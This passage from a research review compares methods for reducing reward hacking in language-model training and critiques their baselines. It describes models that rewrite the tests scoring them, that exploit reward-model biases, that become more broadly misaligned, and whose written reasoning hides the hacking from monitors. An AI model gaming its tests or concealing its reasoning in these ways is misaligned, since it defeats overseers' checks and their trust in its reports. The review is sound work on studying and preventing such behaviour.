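| Judge model, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

In the first row, the KL penalty did worse than no regularization, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 0. A search that included very small values of β should therefore have at least matched the unregularized 52.1 percent. The researchers instead reused β = 0.05 from the preference experiments. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for unregularized training, but mention no such search for the KL penalty. Against a tuned penalty, gradient regularization's 12-point lead in this row would probably shrink to 4 points or less. In fairness, they did not tune γ for these problems either.

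With the judge model, the unregularized policy learned to add excess brackets and new HTML tags. Its accuracy peaked early and then fell, so early stopping would have helped, but the table reports accuracy after training. Another simple option was a better judge. Unregularized training with a 4-billion-parameter judge took 88 minutes and reached about the same accuracy as gradient regularization with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which took 84 minutes.

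On the harder MATH dataset, training with gradient regularization ended at 57.6 percent and unregularized training at 54.8. The two were nearly level after 250 steps. After that, the unregularized policy's score on the hardest problems fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent, while the regularized policy's rose from 15.4 to 16.2. Ackermann and colleagues interpret the decline as reward hacking, in which the policy concentrates on easy questions even though the reward is exact. It could also be ordinary overtraining. They did not test a KL penalty in this experiment.

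Their best argument that the gains are not a tuning effect is that gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all seven comparisons in the two tables, sometimes with a strength chosen for a different task. The size of the advantage is much less certain, and *Directional Alignment* found in a different set-up that gradient regularization delayed hacking only slightly.

### ODIN and the bias towards length

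*ODIN* targets one known flaw of reward models, their tendency to give long answers higher scores. Its reward model has two output heads on a shared network, and the sum of their scores is trained to predict which response raters preferred. One added loss term pushes the first head's score to correlate with length and the second's not to, and another keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal. The policy then trains only on the second head's score.

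The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. The new reward model still had some bias toward longer responses. When raters had preferred the shorter of two responses, it agreed with them 45.4 percent of the time, up from 39.3 percent but still worse than chance.

The search for the ordinary reward model's best PPO settings was unusually large. The full grid had 324 combinations of three learning rates, three limits on the size of each update, four values of β, three reward caps and three batch sizes, though the researchers did not finish every run at the smallest β. Tighter limits on each update improved the trade-off between win score and length by about 2.5 points. But GPT-4 judged responses to only 300 prompts. If a policy wins 40 percent of comparisons and loses 30 percent,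 its win score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the 2.5-point improvement could easily be noise.

ODIN outperformed even this heavily tuned baseline. It also did so under ReMax, a simpler training algorithm, and eight student raters preferred ODIN's policies to others of similar length. The comparison was a weak test of early stopping, though, because the researchers scored only three checkpoints from each run: step 500, the final step (702) and the step with the highest proxy reward. If a run produced its best policy at step 200, that policy would probably not have appeared on the plot. The researchers do not report seeds, and they leave other kinds of hacking to later work.

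### Compressing the representation or the reward

ODIN requires someone to name the bias first. *InfoRM* (2024) and its follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove irrelevant features without naming them. An encoder in the reward model compresses each response, and a small network predicts the reward from the compressed version. Training balances keeping information that predicts the raters' choices against discarding the rest.

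The compressed version also serves as a hack detector. The follow-up measures how far a response lies from the starting model's responses by Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations while allowing for correlations between dimensions. This distance was much larger for responses that GPT-4 had identified as hacks than for ordinary ones. It should ignore changes in wording that do not affect the reward, whereas KL divergence counts every change, so the method could plausibly do better than a KL penalty of any strength.

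But the comparisons determine what counts as relevant. If raters tended to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the compressed version may well keep it. New comparisons could correct that error, so extra preference data is an important baseline for this approach. A tuned KL penalty is another, because it and this approach both measure distance from the starting model.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compresses the reward model's scores without changing the model. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), centres each score and applies the logistic function σ, so the reward rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1.

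Suppose that after centring, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct answer 3 and a hack 3.5. At β = 0.1 without shaping, the KL optimum multiplies the hack's odds relative to the correct answer by 148. Shaping changes the three scores to 0.50, 0.95 and 0.97, which reduces the factor to 1.2. Tuning β alone cannot reproduce this effect. At β = 0.66, the unshaped reward favours correct answers over wrong ones as strongly as the shaped reward does at β = 0.1, but it still multiplies the hack's odds by 2.1. The hack still scores highest after shaping, so shaping weakens the incentive to hack without removing it.

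With PPO on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, PAR beat the other shaping methods in the study. The researchers also compared it with unshaped rewards across four base models and four training algorithms. They report that PAR substantially widens the window in which early stopping works, which would help developers who can check the true reward only occasionally. A wider window does not show that PAR raises the best achievable quality, however. That would require PAR's best checkpoint to beat the best checkpoint of an unshaped run at that run's own best β.

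### Lowering rewards that the data do not support

Dai and colleagues proposed behaviour-supported regularization, which penalizes tokens unlike the reward model's training data, and compared it with KL penalties at several coefficients. Its advantage far from the starting model is therefore less likely to come from one badly chosen coefficient. Training the reward model on more comparisons would enlarge the region its data covers, so the extra-data baseline matters here too.

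Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model itself. They start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

(average score of best-of-n responses) − (average score of reference responses) + w · (prediction loss),

where w sets how closely the model must keep fitting the human comparisons. At each step, the reward model picks its favourite of 64 responses, and training lowers that response's score relative to a reference response. If the comparisons support the high score, lowering it increases the prediction loss. If they don't, the score can fall freely.

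They then trained 1-billion-parameter policies on Reddit summaries, with and without a KL penalty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged the results against human summaries. The table gives win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference model in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

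The KL penalty greatly improved results with the ordinary reward model but worsened them with the pessimistic one. Comparing the two with the penalty would therefore favor the ordinary model by 4.2 points, while comparing them without it would favor the pessimistic model by 33.6. When each model is used with its better setting, the pessimistic one leads by only 0.6 points.

The best evidence for the method is that its policy still wrote good summaries after moving 114 nats from the reference model, which supports Dai and colleagues' view that distance itself is not the problem. The method also clearly beat the KL penalty at continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, scoring 98.3 against 91.8. However, the main results show the ordinary reward model only at 9.2 and 192.6 nats. A weaker penalty or an earlier checkpoint might have done better than either, and an improvement of less than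 one point would erase the method's lead on summaries.

A similar question applies to the best-of-n results, because the ordinary reward model's best n may lie beyond the range Xu and colleagues tried. They highlight n = 64, where the pessimistic reward model reached 39.2 percent and the ordinary one 32.0. At n = 128, the ordinary model had improved to 34.2 percent and the pessimistic one had fallen to 36.8.

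### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, which looks for hacks while the policy trains. Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores, looks for bad habits in the responses that training is reinforcing, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller judge model then checks every response against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Dynalize removes a penalty when the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

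A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was trained for 200 steps on counselling conversations and on short stories. When its reward came only from the reward model, about 60 percent of its counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic". The habits also spread to its reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The table compares the two kinds of training on outside benchmarks.

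| Benchmark and checkpoint | Reward model only | Dynalize | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval), best | 3.69 | 3.92 | 0.23 |
| Counselling (MindEval), final | 3.37 | 3.80 | 0.43 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench), best | 58.9 | 62.1 | 3.2 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench), final | 54.8 | 60.5 | 5.7 |

Comparing each method's best checkpoint gives the reward-model-only run the benefit of early stopping and reduces Dynalize's lead by a little under half in both tasks. The remaining lead is the main reason to think Dynalize does more than delay hacking. Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 both to propose penalties and to score the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But when Kimi-K3 scored the benchmark instead, Dynalize's lead at the best checkpoints was slightly larger, at 0.28.

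The main comparison tests Dynalize, which uses two additional language models, only against training on the reward model alone. A simpler baseline would give the same judge a fixed list of penalties, written once after a short pilot run. If it did as well as Dynalize, developers would not need to keep updating the list. The training loss in both runs already contains a KL term, but the main experiments do not vary its strength. They also use one penalty weight and one run per method for each task.

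Baldo and colleagues tested a version of the extra-data baseline. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the reward model's original 30,000, each pairing a response that triggered no penalties with one that did. The retrained reward model was barely more accurate (78.6 percent against 78.5), and the policy hacked it again, mostly in new ways. But no person labelled the added comparisons. The researchers picked the preferred responses partly because the old reward model had scored them highly, so the new data could pass on that model's remaining errors. Psychologists' judgments of the same responses might have helped more.

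### Missing ensembles and human labels

The table sets out the comparisons whose settings are clearest.

| Method | Simple baselines | Search | Selection signal | Seeds or runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularization, AlpacaFarm | KL penalty, early stopping | 1 to 3 listed strengths, against 2 to 5 for KL | Win rate in training | Three pipelines at 1.5B | 1.6 to 6.4 points above KL |
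| Gradient regularization, GSM8K | KL penalty | One strength each, and a learning-rate search that omits KL | Not reported | Three seeds at 0.5B | 3.3 to 16.8 points above KL |
| *ODIN* | KL penalty, reward cap, length penalty | Larger for the ordinary reward model | Three checkpoints per run, all plotted | Not reported | Higher win score at 210 tokens or more |
| Pessimistic reward model (Xu and colleagues), summaries | KL penalty, best-of-n | One KL strength shown | None given in the main text | One score per method | 0.6 points above KL |
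| Dynalize (Baldo and colleagues) | Early stopping, machine-labelled extra data | One penalty weight | Benchmark score, for the best checkpoint | One run per method and task | 0.23 (counselling) and 3.2 (stories) above the baseline's best |

None of these comparisons includes a reward model trained on additional human labels or a reward-model ensemble, although Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that an ensemble could beat a tuned KL penalty.

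A better reward model could matter more than the choice of regularizer. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, the reward models for the two smaller policies were too inaccurate to use until the researchers doubled the number of comparisons. Among the three pipelines at 1.5 billion parameters, the plain KL penalty's win rate was 10.9 points higher in the one with the most accurate reward model than in the next best. That pipeline also started from a different policy, so the reward model may not account for the whole gap. Replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization in that pipeline raised the win rate by only 1.7 points.

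## New methods for exploitable tests and judges and the baselines they faced

When a model can rewrite the tests that score it, the obvious fix is to remove its write access. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, acknowledge that this is generally simpler than the method they propose. A new method is therefore most useful against loopholes developers haven't found, so it is especially important to test it on a held-out exploit. Most of the comparisons below lack such a test, and most also lack a search over the strength of an ordinary KL penalty.

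### A KL penalty on the prompt alone

A language model predicts each token of a prompt from the ones before it. Reinforcement learning normally ignores these predictions because only the response earns a reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, introduces prompt KL regularization, which penalizes the model when its predictions on the prompt drift from the reference model's. The penalty applies only to the prompt. With this method, hack rates stayed under 3 percent on three tasks, compared with up to 100 percent under standard training.

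The method is based on the idea that a model learns to hack partly by coming to represent the task differently. Two experiments support this. In the first, steering models' internal activations on the prompt gave a better trade-off between hack rate and accuracy than steering them on the response. In the second, swapping prompt activations between models could transfer or reduce hacking.

The closest simple baseline is an ordinary KL penalty, which applies to the response instead of the prompt. The abstract reports no comparison with one. It claims that the method matches or improves accuracy, but that would be easy to achieve if the comparison is with standard training, because a model that hacks in nearly every response solves few problems legitimately. Matching the accuracy of a run with the exploit removed would be stronger evidence.

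In theory, penalizing drift on the prompt guarantees much less than penalizing it on the response. Limiting drift on the response also limits how far the hack rate can rise, but a model could leave all its predictions on the prompt unchanged and still hack every time. Any protection from a prompt penalty has to come from the weights and activations that the prompt and the response share, so only experiments can show how reliable it is.

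A useful experiment would test a range of strengths for separate penalties on the prompt, the response and unrelated text. If the penalty on unrelated text worked as well as the one on the prompt, the benefit would probably come from keeping the weights near their starting values, not from preserving how the model interprets the task.

### How Advantage Modification lowers the reward

Wu and Tang gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the run_tests() function while they trained on programming problems. As in *Steering RL Training*, code that compiled earned 0.5 and code that passed earned another 3. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the start of training, but their own solutions failed the new tests. From about step 10 they mostly attempted honest solutions. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with code that only printed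 a message, and hacking became the dominant behavior. The same three phases appeared across five seeds for each model.

To detect hacks, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding, such as surveys and support tickets. In each pair, one sentence describes gaming a measure and the other describes doing the job properly. They averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two sentences over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut direction". Projecting a response's activations onto this direction gives its shortcut score s. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest response about 97 percent of the time.

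Advantage Modification uses these scores during training. It standardizes them within each group of responses to get z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average, and lowers the reward r of every response with a positive z. Wu and Tang tested two versions:

additive: r − α·z

multiplicative: r · (1 − α·σ(z))

Here α sets the strength and σ is the logistic function. GRPO then computes each response's advantage, its standing relative to the group, from the lowered rewards.

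The published description takes s from the last token of the prompt, which can't be right. The activations there don't depend on the response, so every response in a group would have the same score and the penalty would disappear. The code presumably reads a token in the response, but anyone who reimplements the method should check.

The main experiments use α = 2 for both versions, but this makes one penalty much stronger than the other. The table shows the reward for each hack in a group of 16 if the rest of the responses are wrong but compile. It assumes that all hacks have the same shortcut score and the other responses share a lower one, so the wrong answers keep their reward of 0.5.

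| Hacks in the group | z of a hack | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.04 | 0.53 | −2.45 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 2.35 | 1.26 | −0.98 |

With the multiplicative version at α = 2, a hack with a positive z always gets a negative reward, because σ(z) is more than one half. At α = 1, a hack still gets a higher reward than a wrong answer in all three groups. The measured hack rate for Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0 percent at α = 1 to 24.9 percent at α = 2. The additive version at α = 2 removes the incentive to hack only while hacks make up less than about 31 percent of the group, and its measured hack rate was 64.8 percent. Wu and Tang attribute the multiplicative version's advantage to its focus on high-reward responses. It may also have done better simply because its penalty was stronger.

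### One configuration for every arm

Every arm trained for 200 steps with the same learning rate and a KL coefficient of β = 0.001. Hack rates in the table are the percentage of responses that hacked when write access was restored on test problems. The other columns give the percentage of those problems solved without write access.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hack rate | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
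|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Judge-model penalty | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Exploit removed | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

Wu and Tang matched the configurations but not the tuning. They tried several values of α, from 1 to at least 5, but report no search over the strength of the judge-model penalty. They chose α = 2 from Phi-4-mini's results and seem to have done so on the test problems, because the hack rate at that setting is identical to the one in the main results. They reused that value for Llama, so its results are free of this selection bias.

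Using one β in every arm also means that no arm tests a KL penalty. A passing response earns 3 points more than a failing one, so at β = 0.001 the KL optimum would multiply its odds by e³⁰⁰⁰, and the penalty would provide no restraint. Dividing rewards by their spread, as GRPO does here, changes the exponent but not the conclusion. A stronger penalty might still have been less effective here than with Qwen3-4B, which almost never touched the tests before training. Its effect would depend on how often the two starting models produced a rewrite that worked, since their early attempts mostly failed.

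The judge-model penalty is the most informative baseline that Wu and Tang ran. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether each response seemed to exploit the evaluator, without describing the loophole. The hack rate with the multiplicative version of their own method was lower than with the judge penalty, by 6.7 points for Phi-4-mini and 8.5 points for Llama. Their own two versions differed by 33 to 40 points, so the form and strength of a penalty can matter much more than the difference between these two detectors. A stronger judge penalty might have matched the multiplicative version. They do not report how many seeds they used. They say the judge penalty did worse because it acts only when the model generates text, but this doesn't fit a penalty applied during training.

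Wu and Tang also did not try screening with the shortcut score. They left out trained probes because a probe needs labelled hacks, but screening with their own score would need only a threshold. A fixed threshold could work better than z in a group of only hacks. With z, about half of those hacks would score below the group average and keep their full reward, so training would still reinforce them.

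Wu and Tang also tested a baseline outside their main comparison, replacing the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly, and the hacking never returned. Llama solved fewer of the easier problems and still learned to hack. In a further experiment, they limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, and hacking began sooner as they lowered the limit. Choosing problems the model can often solve is therefore a serious alternative for some models and needs no detector.

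The method also reduced hacking in two newer models, from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in Qwen3-8B. These runs did not include a judge-model penalty for comparison.

### Directional alignment at its best checkpoint

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* gets its trusted directions from a few supervised steps on clean data. The researchers record how each weight matrix changes during these steps and use a singular value decomposition to find the K main directions of change in its output. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions.

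The method is based on a comparison of runs with and without hacking. In a run without hacking, the main direction of change at step 20 had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the one at step 80, where 1 means identical. In a run with hacking, the similarity was about 0.2 lower. Hacking and a larger change of direction therefore occurred together in these runs, but this doesn't show that the change of direction causes the hacking.

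The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems with a loophole in the prompt and measured true reward with the loophole removed. Another method in the comparison, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), looks for solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

| Method | Best true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
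| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| Directional alignment, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Directional alignment, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Directional alignment, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two epochs, directional alignment leads plain training by more than 0.5, but the lead is only 0.017 to 0.036 if both stop at their best checkpoints. With one response to each of 1,498 held-out problems, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013, and choosing the best score favors checkpoints that did well by chance. The study reports no repeated seeds. In this experiment, the method therefore helps mostly because developers don't have to know when to stop training.

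The two-epoch column may also stop just before the protection fails. If the reported batch size counts responses, one epoch takes about 95 steps and two take about 190. The model stayed free of hacking until about step 200 with K = 5 or 10, and for all 400 steps only with K = 1.

The comparison gave every method the same learning rate and a KL coefficient of 0.001, but tried three values of K. Removing part of each gradient can slow training, which would delay hacking by itself, so plain training at lower learning rates would be a useful baseline. Another would use the same clean data differently, for example by mixing it into training. The researchers call their work preliminary, and it can't yet show that directional alignment beats either baseline.

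### Inoculation prompting as first tested

The methods described so far are meant to stop the model from learning the exploit. Inoculation prompting is instead meant to make the exploit depend on a request in the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, not with reinforcement learning.

In their coding experiment, they trained Qwen2-7B on solutions that passed one visible test by returning its expected value. The inoculation prompts asked for this kind of solution, and the researchers removed them for the evaluation. All four prompts led to more correct solutions and less hacking than the main baseline, which trains without a special prompt and adds an instruction to write general solutions when the model is used. With two of the prompts, the model wrote better code than before training, even though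 every training example was a hack. It probably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples. The results average at least five seeds.

Wichers and colleagues also included a comparison with a model trained only on correct solutions, which is an option for developers who can recognize the hacks and remove or replace them. A separate experiment taught a model to expect good restaurant reviews whenever a review mentioned ambiance. They report that the best inoculation prompt recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost to the misleading data, so clean data would still be the better choice there if developers could get it. The study has no KL penalty, and it could not apply a flag penalty to the model's own responses because it trained on fixed examples.

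The researchers searched more widely for inoculation prompts than for baseline instructions, listing 16 and seven respectively in an experiment on sycophancy. Small changes in wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most often produces the unwanted behaviour before training. How often a prompt did this correlated with its later success in four cases, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth case, the starting model followed none of the prompts, so the rule could not be used to choose between them.

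In preliminary experiments, inoculation seemed to protect less well as training went on, which is a concern for reinforcement learning because it can run for hundreds of steps. Reinforcement learning also changes the data, because a model asked to hack will write more hacks. This could explain some of the mixed results in the test-overwriting environment, although the method's success in *Countdown-Code* extended to a second model, Qwen3-8B.

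Wichers and colleagues propose avoiding this by sampling responses under the ordinary prompt and adding the request for the exploit only when updating the model. They describe recontextualization (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) as a related method that uses different prompts at different stages of online reinforcement learning. A flag penalty is a fair baseline for such methods, because developers who know an exploit well enough to ask for it can often detect it too.

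### Less hacking and less harm from hacking

A model that learns to hack its training may also start to behave badly in other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models that learned to hack real production coding environments and then showed behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Preventing the hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and using inoculation prompting all reduced the harm.

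An inoculated model can hack throughout training and still count as a success if it behaves well elsewhere. But it may have learned little about programming from the problems it hacked. Evidence that inoculation limits the wider harm therefore doesn't show that it is a good substitute for a flag penalty or a KL penalty. Those penalties still belong in the comparison, because preventing hacking is one way to prevent the harm that follows from it.

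Later work has made the evidence on wider harm less clear. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reproduced the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models consistently learned to hack, but wider misalignment was inconsistent across evaluations. Replying to a comment on the post, they agreed that low misalignment rates and fairly wide error bars make it hard to say much about their inoculation results.

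Inoculation can also leave harmful behaviour that ordinary evaluations miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work had found that training with such a prompt reduced misalignment under standard evaluation, but the inoculated model still gave misaligned answers under other system prompts, including harmless ones. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour after inoculation. An evaluation should therefore include several ordinary system prompts and a direct request to hack.

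### Ordinary KL penalties and the model's stated reasoning

Developers disagree about whether to use a KL penalty in this kind of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some recent model developers leave it out, but UK AISI reported in a June 2026 investigation that most open frontier training pipelines include something like it.

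In the AISI investigation, researchers trained open models on very hard coding problems, told the models about weaknesses in the environment and asked them not to exploit these. The models learned to hack with and without a KL penalty, but with the penalty their written reasoning was less likely to mention the hacking. The effect appeared in all three seeds for one model and in a single run of another, whose reasoning was already often misleading without the penalty.

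This is weak evidence about whether a KL penalty can prevent hacking, because the researchers tested only one strength, β = 0.02. The penalty also had little chance to help, because they had chosen problems that the model solved less than 2 percent of the time, so honest solutions could earn little reward.

A simple argument suggests why the reasoning and the answer can come apart. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training in which the reward depends on whether a response agrees with the majority of the model's own answers. GRPO's usual KL penalty adds up a cost for every token,

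q − log q − 1,

where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. If a token's probability rises from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, it costs about 1.4. Making such a change to five answer tokens costs about 7, while making it to 200 reasoning tokens costs about 280. The model can therefore keep its old reasoning and change only its answer. But if one early change in the reasoning is enough to redirect everything after it, changing the reasoning may be just as cheap.

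When the AISI researchers applied the penalty only to the final code, the mismatch between reasoning and behaviour fell by roughly half. Adding a small penalty for misleading reasoning removed nearly all of it, although they are unsure what else such training might do. Prompt KL regularization also puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, so it would be worth testing for the same mismatch.

The side effect complicates comparisons in two ways. Adding a KL penalty could weaken a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, so a study that combines the two should measure how well the monitor works at each β. Judging the penalty by emergent misalignment alone could also make it look better than it is. In the AISI experiments, models that hacked with honest reasoning showed about three times as much misalignment as those that hacked with misleading reasoning, so a KL penalty could lower the misalignment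 score while leaving the hacking in place and making it harder to see.

### Testing on exploits that the designers did not know

The table lists the main comparisons for tests and judges. The previous section covers the clearest comparison with a judge-model reward, gradient regularization on mathematics problems.

| Method | Simple baselines | Search | Selection signal | Seeds or runs | Held-out exploit | Result |
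|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt KL regularization | None in the abstract | Not given | Not given | Not given | None reported | Hack rate under 3%, against up to 100% |
| Advantage Modification (Wu and Tang) | Judge-model penalty | α from 1 to at least 5, with no search reported for the judge penalty | Apparently test results for Phi-4-mini | Not given for the main results | None | Hack rate 6.7 to 8.5 points below the judge penalty |
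| Directional alignment | Early stopping, from the best checkpoint | Three values of K, one setting per rival | Best true reward | No repeats reported | None | 0.017 to 0.036 above plain training's best |
| Inoculation prompting (Wichers and colleagues), coding | Training on correct solutions, instruction at test time | Four inoculation prompts | None, all four reported | Five | None | Less hacking than the test-time instruction |

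The hack rates are not directly comparable because Wu and Tang count responses that rewrite the tests, while Wichers and colleagues count solutions that pass the visible test and fail the others, which can include honest mistakes. In studies that count hacks as a share of all rewarded responses, the overall share can change even when the share on each problem does not, because training rewards more responses on some problems than on others, which changes how much each problem counts. Li and colleagues calculated that this effect would raise the overall share by 0.057 at the KL optimum in their multiplication task.

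The methods also differ in how likely they are to work on an unfamiliar exploit. Prompt KL regularization and directional alignment need no description of the exploit, so they could work on a new one without changes. Advantage Modification builds its detector from sentences unrelated to coding, but Wu and Tang chose the shortcut direction over two others, and set α, after seeing how the models hacked. Inoculation is the least likely to work on an unfamiliar exploit, because in the restaurant-review experiment, prompts that described the wrong shortcut worked much less well than prompts that described the right one.

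Researchers could test all of this on EleutherAI's testbed. Each exploit type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker covers the same problems, so they could train one model with the loopholes open and another with them closed. They could reuse the existing split, with 13 exploit types for developing a method and 13 for testing it. The training half has 371 examples, which leaves about 380 of the roughly 750 problems for testing, or about 29 per exploit type. At a hack rate of 25 percent with one response per problem, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points for the overall rate and about 8 for a single exploit type.

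Inoculation prompting would be the easiest method to test there, because EleutherAI's fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B already uses many held-out exploits without being prompted to. One run could use a prompt that names the 13 training exploits, and another a general request to pass the checks by any means. The clean-data baseline would replace the hacked examples with solutions that pass the secure checker.

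Testing the reinforcement learning methods is harder because researchers first need a model that learns these exploits when nothing prevents it. EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were programs that made a genuine but faulty attempt at the task and were accepted by a weak checker. EleutherAI has turned to the GPT-OSS models to find a suitable one.
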